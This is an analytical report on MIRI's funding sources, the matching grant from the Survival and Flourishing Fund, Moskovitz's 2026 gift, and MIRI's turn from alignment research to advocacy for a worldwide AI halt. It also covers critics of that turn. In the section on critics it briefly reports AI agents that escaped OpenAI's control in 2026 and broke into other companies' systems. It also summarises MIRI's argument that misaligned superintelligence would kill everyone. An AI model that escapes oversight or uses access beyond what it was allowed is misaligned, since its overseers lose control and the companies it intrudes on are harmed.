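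The matching condition was new that year. Tallinn called it an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because competition for SFF's funds had become "ridiculously contested". Matching was optional, but applicants who accepted it got a boost in the software's calculations, which included the extra donations a match would attract. Applicants also chose their own rate, with MIRI choosing a one-for-one match and Lightcone Infrastructure choosing 25 cents for each dollar. MIRI may therefore have received a larger award than it would have as an ordinary grant, but it risked losing some of it.

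SFF's two records of the award look inconsistent. The announcement divides it into a $1,392,000 matching pledge and a $215,000 speculation grant, while the full list of grants marks all $1,607,000 as matching. This is probably because MIRI's speculation grant also depended on matching. SFF says that $880,000 of the round's speculation grants did.

### Money for AI Impacts and Sam Eisenstat

SFF has recommended less money for MIRI itself than for pass-through grants to AI Impacts and a research programme led by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat.

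| Round | Project | From Tallinn | From others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | AI Impacts | – | $70,000 (SFF's own account) |
| 2020, first half | AI Impacts | $40,000 | $20,000 (Jed McCaleb) |
| 2021, first half | AI Impacts | $221,000 | $82,000 (Jed McCaleb) |
| 2022, second half | AI Impacts | $546,000 | – |
| 2023, second half | AI Impacts | $179,000 | $162,000 (Future of Life Institute) |
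| 2024 | Eisenstat | $103,000 | – |
| 2025 | Eisenstat | $593,000 | – |
| 2026 | AI Impacts | $112,000 | $239,000 (Dustin Moskovitz) |
| 2026 | Eisenstat | $65,000 | $435,000 (Dustin Moskovitz) |
| Total | | $1,859,000 | $1,008,000 |

MIRI did not receive all of this, because a second charity, Ashgro, was due half of Eisenstat's 2025 grant and an unstated part of the 2024 one. All the rows in SFF's list that mention MIRI add up to $5,411,000, more than twice the amount meant for MIRI's own work.

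The error is worst for the years when MIRI had few other donors. From 2022 to 2024, SFF recommended $990,000 for these two projects and $54,000 for MIRI. MIRI reported about $3.4 million in gifts in those years, so up to 29% of that may have been for other people's work.

Tallinn almost certainly also provided the $221,000 that Founders Pledge paid MIRI for AI Impacts in 2021, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a grant of exactly that size from him for the same project.

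### How MIRI counts the same money

MIRI lists $3,372,000 from SFF, which is $828,000 more than SFF recommended for MIRI's work. Pass-through grants can explain the whole difference, since Tallinn's grants for AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023 and for Eisenstat in 2024 add up to exactly $828,000.

The exact match could be luck, because with so many grants to choose from, some combination might reach the right total. But there is further evidence in the $162,000 increase in MIRI's total for the Future of Life Institute, which is exactly what the institute gave AI Impacts in 2023. MIRI therefore seems to credit donors for money it received on behalf of others.

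If this reading is right, MIRI counts the 2020 SFF grants under SFF, even though Tallinn paid for most of them. The $1,631,447 under Tallinn's name would then be gifts he made outside SFF.

MIRI credits another $1,101,000 to BERI. Tallinn funded BERI's grant programme until he moved it elsewhere in 2019, so most or all of this money was probably his, but there is no public breakdown to confirm it. MIRI lists BERI as a recent contributor, so at least some of the money came after that programme ended.

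### How much did MIRI depend on Tallinn?

A narrow total for 2021 to 2025 includes only the SFF grants that Tallinn funded for MIRI's own work. A wide total includes everything MIRI has credited to Tallinn, SFF and BERI since 2000. From 2021 to 2025, MIRI spent about $32.6 million and had income of roughly $36 million, including investment gains, the December 2025 fundraiser and the match.

| What the total includes | Amount | Share of spending | Share of income |
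|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: Tallinn's SFF grants for MIRI's own work, 2021–2025 | $1,661,000 | 5% | 5% |
| The same, plus his grants for AI Impacts and Eisenstat | $3,303,000 | 10% | 9% |
| Wide: all money ever credited to Tallinn, SFF and BERI | $6,104,447 | 19% | 17% |

The narrow total could be somewhat too low. It excludes any gifts Tallinn made directly in these years, and it excludes the $543,000 grant from late 2020, which MIRI may not have received until 2021. Adding that grant would raise the share of spending to about 7%.

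The wide total is too high for this period. It includes at least $883,000 from SFF's 2020 rounds and anything Tallinn and BERI gave before 2021. It also seems to include the $828,000 for AI Impacts and Eisenstat. The true share of MIRI's spending was probably closer to 5% than to 19%.

The case for dependence is even weaker for most of the period, because almost all of the narrow total is the match that MIRI secured at the end of 2025. From 2021 to 2024, SFF's recommendations for MIRI's own work came to 0.2% of MIRI's spending, so MIRI would have lost very little if Tallinn had refused to fund it through SFF in those years. But by late 2025 MIRI's reserves were below target, and the match equaled more than a quarter of the $6 million it was trying to raise.

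### MIRI's leaders as evaluators

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president, were Main Track evaluators in the 2025 round, in which MIRI received its largest SFF award.

SFF had rules for such conflicts in 2021. Evaluators declared their conflicts at the start, and the group voted on how to treat each one. Evaluators with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to the applicant. One evaluator whom the group barred from funding Lightcone that year thought the rule had cost Lightcone a fair amount of money. The 2025 announcement doesn't describe that year's rules.

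The 2025 figures are consistent with the same rules having applied. Only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million award, or 3%, came from Bourgon and Soares's track, and the four other people on that track could have directed it. This makes it hard to argue that the two men awarded the $1.6 million to their employer themselves.

Evaluators' own organisations also commonly applied. The evaluators in the first half of 2021 included Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. SFF recommended $303,000 for AI Impacts and $1,055,000 for LessWrong in that round. SFF wants evaluators who know the field, and the field is so small that many of them work for applicants.

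Other evaluators had weaker ties to MIRI. Eric Rogstad, who helped evaluate applications when SFF recommended $543,000 for MIRI in 2020, has given MIRI $120,440 of his own money. Zvi has given it $25,010. Neither stood to gain financially from a grant to MIRI, and people often donate to causes they care about. But their donations suggest that MIRI was well known and well liked among the people judging it, which helps when evaluators have little time and rely on people they trust.

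Evaluators barred from funding their own employer can still help it indirectly. Suppose Ben, in the earlier example, worked for the mathematics group and could not fund it. Each dollar he gave the policy group would still make Ann less eager to fund policy and leave more of her money for mathematics, so he could help his employer without intending to. Evaluators and funders may also talk freely outside the process, and SFF says that evaluators in 2025 often considered applications from outside their own track. None of this shows that Bourgon or Soares influenced MIRI's award, but the 2021 rules would not have prevented it.

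Their role also suggests that Tallinn thought well of MIRI. If he divided the Main Track's money equally among its six evaluators, Bourgon and Soares together directed about $5 million to other organisations, three times what MIRI was awarded.

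## Why did MIRI turn to policy and public communication, and did money drive the change?

MIRI lost hope that anyone would solve alignment (the problem of giving AI the right goals) in time, and in 2023 it found the public and politicians readier to listen than it had expected. A shortage of money doesn't explain the change. MIRI announced cuts to its research in December 2020, the same year it received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy and five months before its two big cryptocurrency gifts. But its reserves let it go two years without a plan and then hire for new work before it knew whether donors would support it.

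### A failed project and no replacement

Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the system makes fewer mistakes. Nobody chooses the final numbers, and people who inspect them can't easily tell what the system's goals are. In 2017 MIRI set out to find a different basis for AI that would let designers understand a system's thinking and direct its goals.

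In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares judged that this project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He was more confident that MIRI was moving too slowly to finish its alignment research before somebody built a superintelligent machine.

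MIRI considered housing a wider range of research, committing to one new research approach, or reusing ideas from the failed project. None of these plans included policy work. Some employees left, and others tried to rescue the project. Work on agent foundations continued. Garrabrant was developing a mathematical description of agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were studying how to reason when every available hypothesis may be wrong.

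While MIRI looked for a better plan in 2021 and 2022, it published long discussions with other researchers. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's newsletter stopped in July 2022 and didn't return until April 2024, according to the *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

### Why 2023 changed MIRI's mind

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Both impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made them think companies might need few or no further discoveries to build something that could destroy the world. That autumn MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AI would match people across a wide range of tasks, and the median answer was nine years. In *Malo Bourgon Statement*, his evidence to a US Senate forum the same year, Bourgon wrote that solving alignment might take several generations. If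 both estimates were right, AI would match people decades before alignment was solved.

The same events made MIRI more hopeful about politics. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest AI systems, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the forum that Bourgon attended by asking everyone for their probability of doom, which MIRI would not have predicted at the start of the year.

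MIRI's case for changing course has six steps. The first three come from its longer argument about the danger, which *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) explains for newcomers.

1. AI companies could soon build machines that surpass people at everything. In 2025 MIRI wouldn't rule this out within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still 20 years away.
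2. These machines will very probably pursue goals, and the wrong ones, because nobody knows how to set their goals reliably.
3. A machine far more capable than people that pursued the wrong goals would kill everyone.
4. Alignment research is going too slowly to prevent this.
5. Governments could buy time by agreeing to halt the development of such machines, and the reaction to ChatGPT made an agreement conceivable.
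6. Governments will agree only if officials and voters understand the danger, so explaining it has to come before research.

MIRI had first-hand evidence for the fourth step, although one group's failure is weak evidence about groups that use other methods. The fifth step is the most doubtful, even by MIRI's own account. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, and chose it because every other plan looked worse. If, for example, MIRI gave alignment research a 1% chance of success and a halt a 3% chance, it would have a reason to switch even though it expected to fail either way.

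But those percentages leave out how much MIRI itself can add to each effort. One staff member disagreed with the decision on these grounds in a note to the announcement. They supported a short campaign for regulation but thought MIRI was better at research than advocacy. In their view, government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments about the risk, which MIRI was unusually well placed to supply. The staff member also expected persuading the companies to achieve more over the next one to three years than new laws would.

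### Three objectives and the end of agent foundations

In January 2024, MIRI announced a strategy with three objectives. The first was to make it more likely that major governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The second was to explain MIRI's view of the danger to a wide audience, mainly to help with the first. The third was research, which now included work in support of policy as well as some alignment research. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

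That spring MIRI was hiring communications staff and setting up a team to study technical questions of AI governance. In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, as MIRI does for AI Impacts, but decided it was better to part.

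Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he said that the process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to keep studying when one intelligence can trust another, including a new version of itself, the problem behind MIRI's earlier work on programs that rewrite themselves. He was also tired of secrecy. MIRI's researchers had always assumed that something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but he never knew what, and he thought working in private had slowed them down.

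Lack of money wasn't why MIRI dropped the team. MIRI had begun the year with nearly $20 million, and an independent group would have raised its own money. In the discussion under *MIRI’s June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) on LessWrong, one reader asked why MIRI wouldn't even host such a group, since a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that its leaders didn't have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the research existed. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should use the time to find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to those smarter people.

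Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He came to think the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and could raise money for it. Others hoped that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now pay for the mathematics. But money proved hard to find, and AFFINE, a new organisation that applied to SFF on behalf of several former members, received only relatively small amounts.

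### What the two new teams do

Duleba's communications strategy of May 2024 put policymakers and their staff first. The team also wanted to reach people who advise policymakers, especially those with national security experience, and the voters politicians need to please. It didn't expect to persuade most recognised AI experts or think it needed to. But it wanted to keep arguing with technical readers, because only they could test its claims properly.

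The team divides its output into "rock" (books, websites and other work that stays useful for years) and "wave" (interviews and posts about the news). Somebody might hear Soares on a podcast, look up the book, and then follow MIRI's commentary. Duleba ruled out organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, which other groups were already doing. She also wanted spokespeople besides Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited. Two years later, Soares and Bourgon made all the public appearances that MIRI highlighted in its summer newsletter.

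The team started slowly. It had two people at the beginning of 2024 and hired three more by the end of April. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, it missed its launch dates for a new website. Senior staff knew how clever people tend to misread MIRI's arguments, while some of the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work, and Duleba thought this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published.

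MIRI's Technical Governance Team works out how governments could carry out a halt. Its main product, the draft international agreement of November 2025, would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. Governments can measure that scale by counting the calculations involved. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors have a chance of finding them.

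A limit on computation wouldn't work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. Suppose better methods halve the amount needed every year, and governments set the limit at an eighth of what a dangerous system needs today. After three years, somebody could build that system without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore restricts research too.

In MIRI's middle budget estimate for 2026, about $3.2 million was for outreach and $2.3 million was for research, which includes most of the governance work. The remaining $2.6 million was for running the organisation.

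### How much may a charity lobby?

MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so its American donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. The law doesn't define "substantial", but a charity that wants more certainty can choose the section 501(h) test instead, which limits lobbying spending to a dollar amount.

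Under that test, a charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 that it spends on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. If a charity spends $8 million, the limit is $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $325,000, or $550,000, which is about 7% of its spending. It may use no more than a quarter of the limit, $137,500, to urge the public to lobby legislators. A charity that goes over pays a 25% tax on the excess and can lose its tax exemption if it overspends heavily for several years.

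These limits restrict MIRI less than they may seem to, because lobbying means trying to influence particular legislation. A charity can tell people that superintelligence will kill them, or advise a government department on its regulations, and neither counts toward the limits. It can also publish its views on a bill if it gives readers enough facts to judge for themselves, and testify at a legislative committee's written request.

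Under the 501(h) rules, a proposed treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives begin negotiating it with other countries. Until then, a charity can promote the general idea of a treaty to halt AI with few restrictions. If MIRI persuaded the United States to negotiate one, it would have to start counting the money it spent supporting the treaty as lobbying.

MIRI has acknowledged that its legal status limits its policy work and says it works closely with groups that are freer to campaign. The law leaves MIRI freer to publish books and give interviews than to lobby Congress to pass a bill.

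### Results up to late 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list in September 2025, and by June 2026 it was on sale in seven other languages. Interviews with Soares and Yudkowsky have had millions of views. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned.

The evidence that the book influenced politicians is thinner. At the end of 2025, MIRI wrote that several members of Congress had called it valuable to their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). Bourgon was invited to testify before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher of the governance team was invited to speak about verification to scientific advisers of the UN secretary-general.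 The governance team also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. These events suggest that MIRI had access to officials, but it is hard to tell what the officials did differently afterwards.

In the spring of 2026 MIRI argued in *The Hill*, a Washington political newspaper, that the US government should lead a worldwide halt. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy. MIRI hopes that people who come for those subjects will take an interest in extinction too. A workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted six papers from the governance team. But in April, while hosting an online forum on the danger, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had not seriously discussed it.

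Public attention grew much faster in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. In the following days the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #81* (2026). Within a week, MIRI's Nate Soares published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) for a general audience. In *Fortune*, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares had stopped saving for retirement and thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. MIRI also published a statement by Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on its behalf.

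Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that years of warnings had little effect until a serious incident involving OpenAI's systems and some striking scientific results made people more receptive, and that Coxon happened to give the next warning. If that's right, the surge might have come without MIRI's campaign.

In the 2024 LessWrong discussion, one of MIRI's critics thought that MIRI could get its halt only after a "warning shot", an alarming event that persuaded many more people, and that its advocacy might then make little difference. Events have partly supported his view, since the incidents came before the surge. But MIRI had also argued in January 2024 that groundwork could be useful if a disaster later alarmed politicians. An alarmed government would still need a plan, and few groups had written a draft agreement it could start from.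 MIRI's governance work may therefore prove harder to replace than its publicity, even though far fewer people have heard of it.

### Is the argument good enough, and is MIRI the right group to make it?

Clara Collier reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, the magazine she edits, and thought it left out an essential part of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argued that this claim depends on AI becoming vastly more capable very suddenly, an assumption the book doesn't properly defend. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from failures in weaker systems.

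Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. However slowly AI improves, at some point it becomes able to overpower people, and methods that researchers have tested only on weaker systems must then work the first time. Harms is right that slow progress doesn't remove this moment. Collier still has a point, because people who have had years to study slightly weaker systems are more likely to succeed on the first try.

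Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book offers hardly any empirical evidence. They have a stake in the question because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, but that doesn't answer their objection. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But there is more evidence about present systems than there was in 2025. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe AI agents that escaped their developers' control at OpenAI in May 2026 and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. This supports MIRI's claim that developers can't reliably control what they build, but it is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone.

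Some critics doubt that Yudkowsky is a good guide to the future of AI. In the comments on Duleba's strategy, one reader recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program a machine that would then improve itself, had mocked the neural networks that later succeeded, and had played down the importance of computing power. MIRI's failed 2017 project also avoided gradient descent, although Soares's stated reason was to find a kind of AI that people could align, which is different from predicting which kind would come first. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to be cautious about his forecasts of how and when AI will advance, but it has less bearing on whether today's developers understand their own systems.

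Open Philanthropy had complained about MIRI's manner in 2016, and several people later told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic, ask for less and avoid seeming weird. She replied that many other groups were already doing that, and that people in those groups often agreed with MIRI in private. She also thought that audiences could tell when somebody was managing them. Her main reason was that MIRI was asking for something so drastic that politicians would do it only if they understood the whole reason for it, and that a softer message would lead to a useless compromise. She accepted that some people would dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it.

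The book's reception partly supports her view. Its admirers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general, so the blunt message didn't limit MIRI's appeal to one political camp. Journalists were divided, and some dismissed the book.

The critic who wrote about warning shots thought that MIRI neglected well-informed sceptics. He guessed that Matthew Barnett had put about 100 times as much effort into engaging with MIRI as MIRI had put into engaging with him. He argued that AI companies would find experts to oppose a halt in Congress, and that if most researchers thought MIRI was wrong, many might move to a country that hadn't joined the halt and continue their work there. Another participant answered that policymakers ask different questions from LessWrong's readers, and that MIRI should give its limited time to policymakers. That is sensible for getting policymakers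 to listen at first, but a halt would be hard to enforce against the people who know how to build AI, so MIRI would eventually need to convince more of them.

### Did money drive the change?

Money worries probably didn't prompt MIRI to announce in December 2020 that its main project had failed. Open Philanthropy was paying for about 60% of MIRI's budget, and its grant had a year left to run. MIRI had received about $6.4 million in support that year and decided not to hold a winter fundraiser, preferring to "make our case to donors when our plans are more solid". It then received $20 million in cryptocurrency and still cut its spending.

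The new strategy wasn't an obvious way to attract donors either. More than a year after the change, MIRI still didn't know whether the new work would be easier or harder to fund than the research.

Money more likely removed an obstacle to the change. In 2023 and 2024 nearly seven-eighths of MIRI's spending came from reserves and investments. The announced terms of its largest gift let MIRI move money from mathematics to publicity without asking anyone. If MIRI had still depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its budget, it would have had to consider how its main funder would react to a call in *TIME* for a worldwide ban.

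But the first steps cost very little. Yudkowsky could write an article and give interviews without a large staff, and MIRI had only two people working on communications at the start of 2024. Even a much poorer MIRI could probably have done most of its public work in 2023. It needed its reserves to keep the organisation together until that year and to build the teams afterwards.

A sceptical funder who reviewed MIRI every December would have seen this:

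| End of year | Net assets | What MIRI had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $9.6 million | A failed main project and several ideas for new research |
| 2021 | $29.6 million | No new plan |
| 2022 | $23.8 million | No new plan, and no newsletter since July |
| 2023 | $19.7 million | The *TIME* article, the Senate forum and a new strategy |
| 2024 | $15.2 million | New teams, a late website and few publications |
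| 2025 | About $10 million, before the December fundraiser | A bestseller, a draft agreement and invitations to testify |

Such a funder would probably have cut MIRI's money at the end of 2021 or 2022, and might have done so at the end of 2024, when the book was still nine months from publication. Pressure to choose a plan sooner wouldn't necessarily have helped, because every option MIRI was considering in 2020 was more research, and ChatGPT hadn't yet been released. Some funders back people without asking for a plan, and at least one SFF evaluator felt that way about MIRI in 2024. Others want specific answers. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other groups that had worked hard to show they were effective.

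## Who has paid for the new strategy since the end of 2025?

MIRI raised about $16.3 million between December 2025 and early 2026, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz, who gave $10 million. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and a public fundraiser brought in $1.8 million, which SFF matched with $1.6 million of Jaan Tallinn's money. The public donations would pay for less than three months of the work MIRI had planned for 2026.

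### What the $6 million was for

The December fundraiser was MIRI's first real test of whether donors would pay for its campaign, and MIRI still didn't know what to expect.

MIRI aims to hold two years' reserves, and its $6 million target would have achieved that even if its spending grew to $8 million a year. At its 2025 spending rate of $7.1 million, it would have needed only $4.2 million. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million, so other donors had to give $4.4 million to reach the target. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million, enough for two years' reserves at $10 million a year, which was near the top of its spending projections.

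The table shows MIRI's middle estimate for 2026 in millions of dollars. MIRI rounded its figures, so they don't add up exactly.

| Function | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Research, including most governance work | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Operations | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Between $600,000 and $1 million of the staff costs was for new employees. MIRI couldn't say whether it would hire one or two more people for communications or many more, partly because it didn't know how much it would raise.

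### A slow start and a late rush

Donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on 31 December, when both the match and the American tax year ended. A LessWrong reader had at one point projected that MIRI would raise about $368,000 by the end of the year and lose most of the match. The final total was $1,802,437, or 41% of what MIRI needed from donors.

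MIRI estimates that about 350 people gave. It counts all anonymous donors as one, so the true number is probably higher.

| | Donors | Share of the money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning donors | 155 | 62% | About $7,200 |
| New donors | 195 | 38% | About $3,500 |

Most people gave less than these averages suggest, because only about 50 gave around $5,000 or more.

The 155 returning donors show that some of MIRI's earlier supporters were willing to pay for its new work. But MIRI hasn't published how many past donors stopped giving, so outsiders can't calculate what share it has lost. New donors outnumbered returning ones, which suggests that the campaign or the book reached people who had never supported the research.

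The $1.8 million was three times what MIRI received in gifts in all of 2024. MIRI called the fundraiser its most successful ever, counting the match, which made up 47% of the total. Cryptocurrency prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025, which may have reduced gifts from supporters who hold cryptocurrency.

### What was a matched dollar worth?

SFF pledged to match donations to MIRI one for one, up to $1,607,000, so a donation before the deadline increased the match only if other donors' gifts fell short of that limit.

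Suppose Eve was deciding whether to give $1,000:

| Others give | Match without Eve | Match with Eve | MIRI's gain from Eve's gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $2,000 |
| $1,606,500 | $1,606,500 | $1,607,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,801,437 | $1,607,000 | $1,607,000 | $1,000 |

The last row shows what happened if Eve was one of the actual donors. MIRI passed the limit by $195,437, so it would still have received the full match if any one gift smaller than that had been missing. The donors secured the match together, but hardly any of them, and perhaps none, changed its size on their own.

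Eve couldn't have known this when she gave. By MIRI's final count, donations stood at about $1.22 million before the last day, nearly $400,000 short of the limit. If she thought there was a 60% chance that other donors would fall well short of the limit, she could expect her $1,000 to bring MIRI $1,600 on average.

Eve might also care what would happen to the matching money if MIRI didn't get it. Somebody who worked part-time for SFF explained on LessWrong that any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn, who could spend it on something else. If Eve thought his next-best use of a dollar was 80% as good as giving it to MIRI, moving $1,000 of his money to MIRI would add only as much good as a new $200 donation. Her matched gift of $1,000 would therefore do as much good as giving MIRI $1,200 without a match. If she thought his next-best use was just as good, the match would give her no extra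 reason to donate.

The same person guessed that SFF would have awarded somewhat less, "but not a lot less", if MIRI hadn't asked for a match. If so, MIRI took a real risk for a modest gain, since it could probably have had most of the money unconditionally. The person also expected SFF to be less enthusiastic about MIRI in later rounds if donors responded poorly. A gift to the fundraiser could therefore help MIRI even if it didn't change the size of the match.

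### Two large gifts in early 2026

Counting the match, the fundraiser left MIRI about $2.6 million short of its target, and MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. But in January an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Moskovitz's $10 million followed shortly afterwards and was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI.

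MIRI says that all this money "roughly tripled" its reserves. Its published figures give a smaller increase:

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Expected reserves at the end of 2025, before the fundraiser | 10.0 |
| Donations to the fundraiser | 1.8 |
| SFF's match | 1.6 |
| Anonymous donor | 2.9 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 10.0 |
| Total | 26.3 |

By these figures, MIRI's reserves grew to about 2.6 times their earlier size, before subtracting anything it spent in 2026. MIRI probably rounded this up to three. The $16.3 million in gifts would have tripled the reserves if MIRI had started with about $8.2 million, which is possible because the $10 million was a forecast and MIRI's 2024 tax return points to a somewhat lower figure.

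Without Moskovitz's gift, MIRI would have had $16.3 million, almost exactly two years' spending at its planned budget. With it, MIRI could spend about $13 million a year and still start with two years' reserves, or keep to $8 million a year and have enough for more than three years. MIRI said the money would make it much more confident about hiring and carrying out ambitious plans. It mentioned no conditions on either gift.

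### Why did Moskovitz give?

MIRI thanked Moskovitz but did not say why he donated. The best clue is a statement he made to the *New York Times* in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. In the part of the article that Jacobine reproduces, Moskovitz says he and Cari Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". He thought AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

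A donor with these views has an obvious reason to support MIRI, but Moskovitz was asking only for a slowdown, which companies could do voluntarily, while MIRI wants governments to enforce a halt. He also made the statement many months after his gift, and the quoted part of the article doesn't mention MIRI.

The gift is more striking because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which would probably lose much of its value if frontier AI development halted worldwide. He wouldn't lose a personal fortune if MIRI succeeded, because he and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid personally profiting from its sale. But the nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name, could have billions of dollars less to spend.

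The gift is also surprising because Moskovitz had openly criticized rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong. In earlier comments on the EA Forum, he blamed their habit of discussing ideas separately from their social context for making room for things he objected to. He wrote that he couldn't control what effective altruists tolerated, "but I can control whether I fuel it". He may have changed his mind about rationalists or come to think that MIRI's campaign mattered more than his complaints about them. He may also have had more time to consider such gifts, since he stepped down as chief executive of the software company Asana in 2025. In 2024, Good Ventures had given its leaders' limited attention as one reason for withdrawing from some areas.

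It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, had any part in the decision. MIRI credits the gift to Moskovitz alone, but Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* lists him as a board member, so he could easily have asked its staff for advice without a formal recommendation. In his forum comments, he also warned readers that many Open Philanthropy employees disagreed with him and wanted to keep working with the people he was criticising. Some of them may have had a higher opinion of groups like MIRI than he did.

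### Moskovitz as a donor to SFF's 2026 round

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opened its 2026 round, it expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. Its results list Moskovitz as a second donor on about 70 grants, and show him providing about $29 million and Tallinn about $34 million, including Tallinn's matching pledges. Tallinn's share alone is within SFF's original estimate, so the round exceeded that estimate because of Moskovitz's contribution.

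Some of the grants under his name would have been surprising two years earlier. The largest, just over $3 million, is for Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the groups Habryka had said could not get Open Philanthropy's support. A grant of $1.36 million is for Palisade Research, which shows policymakers how AI systems could carry out attacks, and $480,000 is for PauseAI Global, which organises protests for a halt.

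These grants are weaker evidence of Moskovitz's own views than the gift to MIRI, because SFF's evaluators recommended them. But SFF's funders have the final say, so he could presumably have refused to fund a group that he thought would damage his reputation. He was at least willing to be publicly associated with the groups that received the grants.

Moskovitz also provided about four-fifths of the round's money for the two projects MIRI hosts, but MIRI received nothing for its own work. MIRI may not have applied, and if it did, the evaluators could see that its reserves already exceeded its target.

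Tallinn and Moskovitz now give together through Lightcone Commons as well as SFF. Habryka announced the new fund in 2026. Like SFF, it uses the S-process, but it aims to run four rounds a year and take up less of everyone's time. Its first money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others.

### Should MIRI have to show results?

Smaller donors were more demanding. When MIRI announced its fundraiser on the EA Forum, one reader asked for a list of what it had produced and spent over several years. He understood that MIRI had kept some research secret because publishing it might be dangerous, but said it could still disclose roughly what each project was, how many hours it had taken and whether it was still going. He thought secrecy might work with a few wealthy donors but was a poor way to raise millions from the public.

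Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that secrecy wasn't the main reason. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in detail. Some donors accept that most of these attempts will fail and hope for "the occasional home run". Sabien agreed that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI. He said that MIRI had posted on the EA Forum mainly to reach the few people there who liked its approach, and because the two communities had a long history.

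The reader wasn't satisfied. Several other organisations, including Rethink Priorities and Founders Pledge, also change plans often or take on unusual projects, but still have to explain themselves to donors. He wanted to know which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what those projects showed about its ability to carry out the next ones.

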